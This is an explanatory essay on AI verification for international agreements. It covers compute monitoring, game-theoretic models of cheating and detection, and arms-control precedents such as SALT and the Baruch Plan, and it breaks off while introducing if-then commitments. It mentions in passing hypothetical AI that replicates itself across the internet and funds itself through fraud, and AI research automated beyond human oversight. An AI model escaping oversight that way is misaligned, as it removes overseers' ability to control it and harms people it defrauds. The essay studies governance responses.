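# Would Earlier Verification Tools Let Nations Agree on Dangerous AI Before It Arrives?

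## What is AI verification, and what would it mean for the tools to come first?

AI verification means checking whether a state or company follows the rules it has accepted on building and using artificial intelligence. Much of the research concerns agreements between rivals, especially the United States and China, neither of which would take the other's word that it was complying.

A recurring claim in that research is that building verification tools early could let rivals agree to limit a dangerous AI system before anyone has it. Two rivals might both accept a limit if each could check that the other was complying, but the tools for checking take years to build.

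*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, says only that verification "could expand the scope for cooperation" on risks that cross borders. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, goes further. It argues that states generally have an interest in getting better at verification because it widens the range of deals open to them. It does not predict that a deal will follow, and it says that AI computations will stay largely unverifiable without political will.

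### What verification covers

Some definitions of verification are broader than others. Harack and colleagues count any process by which states can assess each other's compliance, including reporting and monitoring. Treaty questions are easier to discuss with a narrower definition, in which verification means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping its rules, well enough that the other parties will rely on the result. Monitoring means collecting the observations used for verification, such as power use, network traffic and inspectors' reports. For example, metering a data centre's electricity use is monitoring. It contributes to verification only if somebody can infer from the readings, with some confidence, whether the data centre has trained a forbidden model.

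Verification can work "well enough" without giving certainty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, that a checking party might settle for 90 percent confidence. Detection should also be timely, meaning early enough for the others to respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage.

The literature borrows two terms from computer security: the prover, whose computers are being examined, and the verifier, who examines them. In a treaty between two powers, each would be both. A verifier can learn some things without the prover's help, by using satellites and spies to find construction sites, power lines and sometimes much more. Harack and colleagues doubt that such methods can reliably show what a rival's computers are calculating, so they rely mainly on methods in which the prover takes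 part. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, places AI towards the harder end of a range of verification problems. A parent can usually tell whether a child has brushed its teeth, even if the child tries to fool them, whereas evidence about a nuclear-armed state may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured.

Verification is different from evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a treaty requires developers to test every powerful model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before releasing it widely. The evaluation produces a score, while verification has to establish that the tested model is the one in use, that nobody rigged the test, and that no untested model is running elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could have a perfect set of tests but no way to run them confidentially, or no idea that a hidden model exists.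 Conversely, inspectors might prove that a model stayed below a limit on training computation, but the limit might be a poor guide to danger.

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's job into four parts:

- confirm that the prover's declared uses of its computers really took place as declared;
- confirm that those uses comply with the rules;
- confirm that the declared computers did no undeclared work on a large scale;
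- confirm that no large collection of undeclared computers exists.

A cheater needs to beat only one of these checks, so a scheme is roughly as strong as the weakest one.

Enforcement is what the parties do after they find a violation, such as imposing sanctions or export controls, withdrawing from the deal, or taking harsher measures. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states and the UN Security Council, which decide how to respond. Some proposed AI hardware would combine verification and enforcement, because a chip that blocks forbidden work both shows compliance and compels it. Harack and colleagues accept that an agreement needs both, but address only verification. Even if better verification tools arrive early, nations will still have to work out enforcement.

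### Why computing power is the usual thing to check

Most proposals focus on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons for this focus. Advanced AI requires compute, and the amount used to train the leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large installations are easy to spot. Suppliers can withhold chips and inspectors can count them, whereas anyone can copy data or algorithms. There are also few suppliers, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

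Electricity and algorithms look like worse targets for verification than chips. Baker and colleagues note that electricity has too many other uses for a verifier to account for all of it without being very intrusive, and that algorithms take up almost no space and are easy to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a single training run over many sites.

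Compute is still only a proxy for what negotiators care about. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they admit that a model using less compute might still be dangerous. They also expect violations to get easier every year, as chips improve and algorithms need fewer of them. They therefore think verification could not hold back a given capability forever, but could monitor the most advanced systems while others prepare defences. A tool designed around today's large training runs may thus lose some of its value if it arrives late, even if it works as planned.

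### Three dates and their possible orders

In this debate, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm. The main example is now automating AI research without effective human oversight. Three dates matter for any such capability. The tool-ready date is when parties that distrust each other could first install a verification tool and rely on it. The agreement date is when they accept binding limits. The capability date is when the capability first exists anywhere, whether or not outsiders know about it.

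The dates can fall in six orders.

| Order | What it means for a negotiator |
|---|---|
| Tools, agreement, capability | The limit comes with a working check, and neither side has to surrender anything it already has. |
| Tools, capability, agreement | The checks work, but a side that already holds the capability will want a price for giving it up. |
| Agreement, tools, capability | The parties sign on the promise of later checks, so the text needs stopgaps for the interval. |
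| Agreement, capability, tools | The limit exists on paper when cheating first becomes possible, and nobody can reliably tell who is cheating. |
| Capability, tools, agreement | The talks concern an existing danger, and the checks must also uncover what each side built earlier. |
| Capability, agreement, tools | The parties sign under pressure and make do with inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies. |

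People who want the tools early hope for the order in the top row. But early tools are not the only way to an early agreement, because the parties could also sign before the capability arrives and build the tools after signing. The claim is also that finished tools would cause an agreement to come sooner, or make possible one that would otherwise never come. If the tools were ready first but governments signed for unrelated reasons, the claim would be false even though the order matched.

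All the dates in the table are less precise than they look. A tool can be ready for one rule but useless for another. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could already verify a joint research fund. They judged that rules on data-centre computation could not yet be verified but could be after five years of serious effort, and that detailed rules on AI weapons would be verifiable only to a limited degree even then. Capabilities tend to arrive gradually, and rivals may disagree about whether a threshold has been passed. An agreement can also have two dates, one for signing and one for when restraint begins. In an if-then commitment, a party promises now to take a stated measure once AI reaches a stated level of capability or risk, so the two dates may be years apart.

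The nearest thing to an agreement between the two main rivals, the US and China, is recent and modest. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported in September that presidents Trump and Xi had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Talks and an incident channel may make it easier to agree on limits later, but they are not themselves limits that anyone could verify.

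### What "available" can mean

Writers on verification call tools "available" or "feasible" at very different points in their development. Five stages are worth keeping apart.

An idea exists as a description, perhaps with a security analysis. One example is the neutral data centre, a building that rivals would construct and guard together so that each could run checks on the other's secret data there. A prototype works at least once, on a small scale, among people who want it to succeed. The engineering firm Amodo is building one on a single rack of Nvidia chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. The prototype combines network taps with a method for re-running declared work to see whether the results match. The taps are devices on a data-centre cable that record the passing data or commit to a record of it. Amodo sells its skills in this field,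 so it has an interest in sounding hopeful.

A tool is adversarially tested once capable people have tried hard to defeat it and reported what they found. Amodo describes a testbed for this at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. A tool is manufactured once it is produced in quantity by a process that both sides trust. This is very hard to meet for advanced chips, because Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect the full structure of a finished chip without destroying it. A tool is installed once it is in enough data centres that a cheat cannot simply use the others. Harack and colleagues estimate that a new feature built into AI chips would need several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. Separate devices attached to existing equipment might need only months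 of focused work from design to deployment.

The tool-ready date falls at the fourth of these stages, when a tested tool is in production and installation can begin. Tools do not always pass through the stages in order. Several makers of AI chips already sell or plan versions of confidential computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing the other's. The feature is already partly installed, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that they would withstand every attack a state could mount. A defence ministry could therefore reasonably refuse to rely on the feature even though it is on the market.

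Methods that depend on people are further along than technical ones. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, and that such access can often replace missing technology. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as ready to implement, but their effect is uncertain because it depends heavily on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the technical approaches to need years of further research. The UN board found no consensus on whether hardware good enough for use between states is possible, though the most optimistic experts suggested it could take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale.

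### From the 2020 report to the 2026 letter

Researchers in the field usually trace it to April 2020, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The group, who came from OpenAI, Google, Intel and many universities and institutes, objected that AI companies had adopted ethical principles that outsiders could not check. They proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine, and recommended ten measures to help developers do this. Four were institutional, such as outside audits and rewards for people who find flaws. Three involved software, such as audit trails, and three involved hardware, such as secure chips and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

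In 2020, Brundage and colleagues left treaties to an appendix, but one of the questions they imagined a developer asking was whether its competitors would follow good practice or cut corners to get ahead. Later work applied the same question to governments. Scher and Thiergart asked how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral deal, and the Oxford and RAND reports followed in July 2025. Brundage is an author of both 2025 reports, Scher is an author of the Oxford one, and the UN board drew on a roundtable that included Baker, Brundage, Harack and Scher. Because the same people contributed to several of these works, any agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if the works were independent.

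The subject reached a much larger public on 28 July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances, without necessarily stopping it. The letter had 1,134 signers on the day of publication, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Its website listed 1,171 a day later, and that afternoon *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 1,200. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

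According to the letter, the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may then need the option to buy time. Competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world today "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier together. The signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of them do not want a pause, only the option of one. Others go further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI calls for coordination to slow the race, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

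The statement does not use the word "verification". Amodo takes the missing technical tools to mean verification technology, which is a natural reading but also a convenient one for a firm that builds it. Governance tools could equally mean laws, licences or a treaty body. The premise that the tools are missing matches what Scher and Thiergart and the Oxford researchers found for hardware, but it is less true of inspections and whistleblower programmes. The signers have unusual authority on when the capabilities might arrive, since many of them work on the systems in question, but much less on whether Washington and Beijing would sign anything once the tools were ready.

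## Why would having the tools make an agreement more likely?

The argument that better checking leads to agreement comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Applied to two AI powers, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- both powers would rather hold back together than race;
- each fears holding back alone;
- a reliable check on the other would remove that fear;
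- therefore the lack of reliable checks is what keeps them from agreeing.

Baker and colleagues similarly warn that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can trust others to do the same. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The conclusion also assumes that nothing else would stop the two powers from signing.

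### Do both powers prefer restraint?

The first premise probably holds for ordinary weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that arming is expensive (the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016) and that two rivals would both save money by negotiating the same outcome without arming.

This reasoning fits AI less well because a model with dangerous abilities, unlike a battleship, may also earn a great deal of money and speed up medical research. A state would give up those benefits only if it expected to avoid something worse, such as a war or an AI system that nobody can control.

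How much danger it takes to make mutual restraint worthwhile depends on the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, so without some further danger they have no reason to want restraint, a situation game theorists call a Deadlock. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome over the whole race only once the maximum risk of disaster from unsafe play passes about 13 percent. That figure follows from payoffs chosen for an experiment and is not an estimate of any real risk. But it shows that the first premise depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is, and two governments could easily disagree about that.

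*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the US and China would both prefer that nobody built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because building it carries a real chance of provoking a war, losing control of the system or upsetting a country's own political order. The paper calls this a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side wants to cheat on a rival that is holding back, and each races only because it doubts the other. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the US has another selfish reason to hold back, since a rival afraid of American dominance might start a preventive war.

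*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view that states care more about relative capability than about safety, because defeat by a rival is a more immediate threat than loss of control. It measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If that multiple is below one, both countries gain by advancing together, and on this measure alone they would have no reason to stop. They would prefer joint restraint only because of the danger of the AI itself, which governments are likely to discount, according to the paper.

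Some sceptics reject the first premise altogether. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the international order and its opponents want to overturn it. Verification tools could not resolve that conflict. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) is less absolute. It argues that governments have sought agreements for disarmament, stability or advantage, often for several of these reasons at once, and finds such a mixture in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Two powers could therefore sign the same limit for different reasons, but one that signs for advantage will lose interest if the advantage disappears. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, first asks why adversaries would negotiate at all, and then discusses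 how to make an agreement enforceable. Whether Washington and Beijing prefer restraint is a factual question that no model can settle.

### The risk of holding back alone

The second premise is easier to defend. A country that stops on its own may lose its lead and still face the danger. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If one country refrains from building it carelessly but another builds it carelessly anyway, the first country is at a strategic disadvantage and the terrorists still get help.

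The disadvantage may be smaller than it looks, at least for the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that is six months behind and advances through both its own research and the leader's discoveries. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to absorb as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan, an economist, derives the 81 percent from an assumed lag and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have access to less capable American models.

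If this is right, a leader could pause briefly without an agreement or verification and still stay ahead, but during a long pause the follower would eventually overtake it. The fear of holding back alone is therefore a stronger obstacle to a lasting limit than to a delay of a few months.

### How good does a check have to be?

The third premise is that checking removes the fear. An example with invented numbers shows when it would. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and a race is worth 1. A side that cheats without being caught gets 4, but if its rival catches it, the agreement collapses into a race and the cheater gets 1.

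Let *p* be the probability of detection. A cheater can expect 1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*), which comes to 4 − 3*p*. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 4 − 3*p*, so *p* must be at least 1/3. Even a tool that misses two-thirds of violations would be enough.

Now suppose that undetected cheating is worth 10, because the secret project might produce a decisive military or economic advantage. The cheater's expected payoff becomes 10 − 9*p*, so *p* must be at least 7/9, or about 78 percent. If the other payoffs stay the same, the required *p* rises with the value of undetected cheating.

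| Value of undetected cheating | Lowest detection probability that makes restraint pay |
|---|---|
| 4 | 33% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 100 | 98% |

A tool that catches half of all cheaters would support an agreement only in the first row. If the prize grows as AI gets closer to a dangerous capability, a crude tool that would have been good enough early on stops being good enough, and engineers have to meet a rising standard. Coe and Vaynman derive the same relationship in a more general model, in which a state needs closer monitoring the faster it could arm and the more it would gain by doing so. The standard rises even before the prize exists if governments come to believe in it.

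The danger may grow along with the prize, however, which would make cheating easier to deter. Suppose undetected cheating is still worth 10, but a race has become so hazardous that its value is −5. A cheater now has more to lose from being caught, so the required detection probability falls from 78 to about 47 percent. If cheating is so dangerous that it is worth less than 3, nobody is tempted, and verification only has to reassure each side that the other is complying. *The Manhattan Trap* calls this a trust dilemma. So later agreements do not always need better tools, but they do if the expected gains from winning grow faster than the fear of what a race would bring.

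The illustration also assumes that a cheater who is caught loses the prize. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank that also published Trachtenberg's article, doubts this because of how past treaties have gone. It says the United States is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations, because it wants to protect the arms-control process, and keeps observing agreements long after the other side has stopped. In the case where cheating is worth 10, suppose the injured side responds to only three out of four violations it finds and the cheater keeps the prize in the fourth. Even a tool that caught every violation would then fail to deter cheating, because the chance of losing the prize would be 75 percent and the agreement needs 78 percent.

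### Catching a violation in time

Verification is useful only if the other side can detect a violation and respond before it is complete. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a secret project would take nine months, that inspectors would discover it after four, and that the other government would then need three months to restart its own programme. That government would have two months to spare. If better algorithms shortened the secret project to six months, its response would come a month too late, even if inspections were just as good. The *p* in the illustration above must therefore mean the chance of catching a violation in time to respond.

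Harack and colleagues note that the time a state would need to build a bomb helps determine how often other states insist on inspecting it. Between the world wars, battleships were easier to monitor because they took years to build, mostly in the open. According to Coe and Vaynman, spies and newspapers were enough to police the naval treaties, and any important violation would have been discovered while the other powers could still respond. An AI project has nothing as visible as a ship under construction.

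Gan applies the same comparison to a pause in AI development. The two sides stop building more capable models but keep accumulating chips, with total computing power doubling every six months, so a side that breaks the pause later has more computing power to use. In Gan's example, a follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years into it. Deterring a violation takes more monitoring when the victim has less time to respond. Once the available time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, the burden of that monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits to the parties.

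The model also suggests that better tools could make a pause last longer. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last 31.8 months instead of 18.9, but if it costs twice as much, the pause is not worth starting. A commitment by both sides to matching safety research, if they can verify it, extends the original 18.9 months to 25.5. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. But Gan assumes that chips keep accumulating throughout, and a treaty that also slowed their accumulation should make cooperation last longer.

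Gan's figures in months are not forecasts, because they depend on assumed national payoffs and on a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. In the model, cheap monitoring makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one. Even when cooperation is possible, each side's best reply is still to race if it expects the other to race.

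A government could also break an agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and starting a race. Detecting this would be trivial, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on how quickly the other side could respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges agreements by how much such a move would improve the first defector's chance of winning. By that test, an agreement that relies only on verification may look less stable than one in which the chips themselves block forbidden work, because a state could abandon it more suddenly. But the verification-only agreement would be less exposed to a catastrophic failure that affected only one side.

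### What else would the inspectors learn?

The fourth step of the argument has a weakness even if both sides want restraint and punishment is certain, because a state can nearly always make itself checkable by admitting foreign inspectors. If the lack of checking were the only obstacle, rivals would admit inspectors and sign an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman explain why states seldom agree to limit arms. Monitoring that reveals cheating can also reveal secrets and weaknesses that the monitoring state may exploit, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state might arm and another might monitor it. The monitoring must be close enough that cheating would probably fail, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the deal. For many weapons, no level of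 monitoring meets both conditions, so no agreement is possible.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their main examples. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

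In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. That would have made France doubt Britain's promise to protect it against Germany.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the prize and however slow the other side's response. They reason that, with perfect monitoring, a violation leaves the victim where it would have been without a deal, knowing that its rival is arming. This assumes the victim can respond as well as it could before the deal. A country that had dispersed its research teams during a long pause might not be able to, so timely detection could still matter.

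Privacy-preserving tools are meant to come close to this ideal case. A device might examine a rival's records inside a sealed system, report only whether the rival had broken the rules, and then erase its copy of the records. Harack and colleagues suggest that a mechanism that revealed only whether a state had complied might avoid the trade-off entirely. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it would let a state safely accept more monitoring.

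The negotiations for the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles offer a precedent. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military was resisting inspection more to hide its own incompetence than to protect real secrets. Both the sensor and this political reassessment contributed, and it is hard to say how much the sensor would have achieved alone.

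Arms control may be harder for AI than for missiles. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found that arms control almost always failed when the technology was both hard to tell apart from its civilian version and widely used throughout the economy and the armed forces. They expect AI to meet both conditions, so they recommend limiting what states do with it instead of what they possess, although this means responding only after the harm.

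Their first condition may matter less for the agreements at issue here. A limit on all training above a certain size would apply to military and civilian projects alike, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. The second condition is harder to avoid, because the same data centre may hold company secrets, customers' data and military work. An agreement would then depend on whether both sides believe the device is really sealed. Coe and Vaynman similarly worry that a rival's spies might infiltrate neutral inspection teams, as the CIA did in Iraq.

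The trade-off also shrinks if there are few secrets left to protect. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that AI companies already leak so much that they would lose little by admitting foreign inspectors, and that a slowdown needs no new technology. Governments would have to agree that their secrets are already lost, which may be difficult even if it is true.

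### From shutdowns to narrower limits

Better tools could change what states are able to agree to, as well as whether they agree. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made this case in August 2026 in a response to the AI employees' letter. It said that governments wanting a reliable international agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, and warned that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing unless the tools improved. Better tools could let governments restrict only the most dangerous activities.

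Suppose a rule prohibited using large amounts of computing power for AI systems that conduct AI research on their own. The same chips could run this research in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. A satellite can help show that a data centre has shut down, but it cannot distinguish these two uses. Without a tool that can, a cautious negotiator might insist on turning everything off, and the other side would have to give up the profitable uses along with the dangerous one.

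Coe and Vaynman mention a similar choice from the years between the world wars. Inspectors could not easily tell military vehicles from civilian ones, so the powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles. Such a ban would have been much easier to verify but extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues see a milder version of this choice in American export controls, which keep advanced chips out of whole countries to prevent certain military uses. If the United States could verify how buyers used the chips, it might be able to sell more of them.

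This is perhaps the most persuasive reason to think tools would help, because it also strengthens the doubtful first premise. Two governments that would reject a general shutdown might both prefer a narrow limit to a race. In the illustration, suppose a narrow limit raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, because both sides keep most of their AI industry. When undetected cheating is worth 10, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 78 to 67 percent.

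But under a narrow limit, a potential cheater would still have its data centres running and its researchers working, so it could begin a violation at once and might complete it sooner. Verifiers would have to detect the violation faster, and among a large amount of permitted work. The Institute for Progress says none of the tools it has in mind for this, from power meters in data centres to AI inspectors that do not retain what they read, is mature.

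## Is it easier to agree before the dangerous capability exists?

Building verification tools early is most useful if rivals find it easier to limit a dangerous capability before anyone has it. There are good reasons to expect this, but a capability nobody has seen is hard to define and easy to dismiss. Past attempts to limit weapons early have had mixed results.

### What makes early bargaining easier

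Before a capability exists, no country can be sure of getting it first, so each has a reason to accept a limit on everyone. Scholars of international institutions call this a veil of uncertainty. Negotiators who cannot tell whether a rule will help or hurt their country tend to prefer rules they could accept either way.

As an invented example, suppose winning a race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth −10, and a limit on both sides is worth 1 to each. A country that puts its chance of winning at 50 percent expects 0 from racing, so it prefers the limit. If it puts its chance above 55 percent, it prefers to race.

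Suppose one country pulls ahead, and both agree that its chance of winning has risen to 80 percent. The leader now expects 6 from the race, so it will refuse a limit worth 1. But the follower expects −6, so the limit would leave it 7 better off and the leader 5 worse off. If the follower offered the leader something worth 6, such as access to its markets, both would be better off with the limit than with the race. A late agreement is therefore possible, but the follower would have to make a large concession to get it.

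Early talks can also fail because both countries are too optimistic. If each country believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects 2 from the race. Together they would want at least 4 from a limit worth only 2 in total, and no payment between them can make up the difference. Uncertainty helps only if it makes both sides cautious. Two optimistic rivals may not reach a deal until one has visibly fallen behind.

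Both governments already have some idea of which country will develop dangerous AI first, because they know that American companies lead. But neither can be sure that the lead will last until AI can automate its own research.

Early limits also face less opposition because there is less to dismantle. A weapon already in service has a budget and factories, and officers and legislators want to keep it. Similarly, once an AI system did its own research, a company's plans would depend on it. Negotiators who act sooner face opposition only from the people who hope to build the system, although in AI those people already run some of the world's richest companies.

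Some limits are also easier to check before a capability exists than afterwards. Training a leading AI model occupies thousands of chips for months, so other countries have some chance of noticing. The finished model is a set of files that fits on a few hard drives. Inspectors could enforce a ban on training such a model by watching data centres, but they would have to search for copies to enforce a ban on possessing one.

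### Collingridge's dilemma of control

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can still change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

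One of his examples was a British royal commission from the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the larger harms were clear, whole towns and industries depended on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that young technologies keep changing form, and that their effects show only after people use them on a large scale.

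AI specialists have already changed their minds about what to limit. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) recalls that some early company safety policies mentioned autonomous replication, in which an AI system spreads across the internet and funds itself through fraud. Painter, the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, came to see the automation of AI research as the more important turning point. The initial policies did not cover it, and a treaty written at the same time might have left it out too.

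Collingridge was mainly concerned with how a society controls its own technology. Rivalry between countries makes early agreement harder, because either side may expect better terms later. The country that is ahead may want to reach the capability first and then bargain from strength, or not bargain at all. The country that is behind may want to catch up first, because a freeze would make its disadvantage permanent.

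### Four attempts to limit a weapon early

Four cases from the history of arms control show how these considerations worked in practice.

| Case | When the capability appeared | When the parties negotiated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | First American bomb in July 1945, first Soviet bomb in August 1949 | From June 1946 | No agreement |
| Outer Space Treaty | Both powers had the rockets and warheads by the early 1960s, but neither had put a nuclear weapon in orbit | Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 | No known nuclear weapon in orbit |
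| Multiple-warhead missiles | American tests from August 1968 and deployment from June 1970 | SALT I talks from November 1969 to May 1972 | No limit on multiple warheads |
| Blinding lasers | Prototypes, and one weapon on the market, by 1995 | Protocol adopted in October 1995 | No known large-scale use |

In the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to give up a capability that it alone had. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

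Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and would work out the controls separately. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb, and under Gromyko's plan the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check for such a program. The commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

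If a working system of control had already existed, one side would have had to trust the other for a shorter time. The two sides might still have failed to agree, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb after Hiroshima. The case is also a poor test of early bargaining, since the United States had already built and used the weapon. It is closer to a negotiation in which one AI power has automated its research and the other has not.

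Missiles with several warheads that can hit separate targets are better evidence that delay can make agreement harder. The United States first tested them fifteen months before the SALT talks began and started deploying them during the talks, before the Soviet Union had tested any. In 1970 the United States offered to ban testing and deployment but not production, which would have stopped the Soviet Union from developing the technology. It also insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Soviet leaders were almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up.

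SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973. Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

A ban had also become harder to check. Radars and ships could observe flight tests, and no military would readily rely on a missile it had not tested. Once testing was over, satellites could count missile silos but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. In 1967 the two powers could probably have checked a ban on testing from outside, but by 1972 a ban on deployment would have required inspectors to look inside the missiles. AI developers can train and test a model indoors, so outsiders would have less to see even at the early stage.

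The Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had done so, although the United States had exploded one about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962. The treaty did not provide for any inspection of satellites. The ban has apparently held, although it has come under strain. The Soviet Union soon deployed a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit, and the American government chose not to treat it as a violation. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

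Neither side gave up much by signing, because missiles on land and in submarines could deliver a warhead more cheaply and accurately than a bomb in orbit. A government seems very unlikely to consider automated AI research equally dispensable.

The protocol on blinding lasers came at almost the last moment. Sweden and Switzerland had called for a ban in 1986, and by 1995 a Chinese company was marketing such a weapon and the US Army was developing another. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no verification system and does not prohibit development or production. It also permits lasers that blind people incidentally while being used for another military purpose, and armies kept their rangefinders and targeting lasers. The US Army cancelled its weapon at about the time of the agreement.

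The narrow definition made the protocol easier to accept, and negotiators of an AI agreement might do well to copy it. But the definition depends on what a weapon's designers intended, and an AI model can acquire dangerous abilities that its developers did not intend.

The major powers could do without the weapons covered by the two successful bans but badly wanted those in the two failed cases, so we can't use these cases to separate the effect of acting early from the effect of asking countries to give up little. The missile talks are the best evidence for acting early, because waiting made a possible method of verification useless. But the American government could have sought a ban before testing the missiles, and went ahead with the tests because it wanted the missiles.

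### If-then commitments

One way around Collingridge's dilemma is to agree on terms now and apply them only when the danger is close. Such an if-then commitment needs a trigger, a way of measuring whether anyone has reached it, a required response, and somebody to decide.

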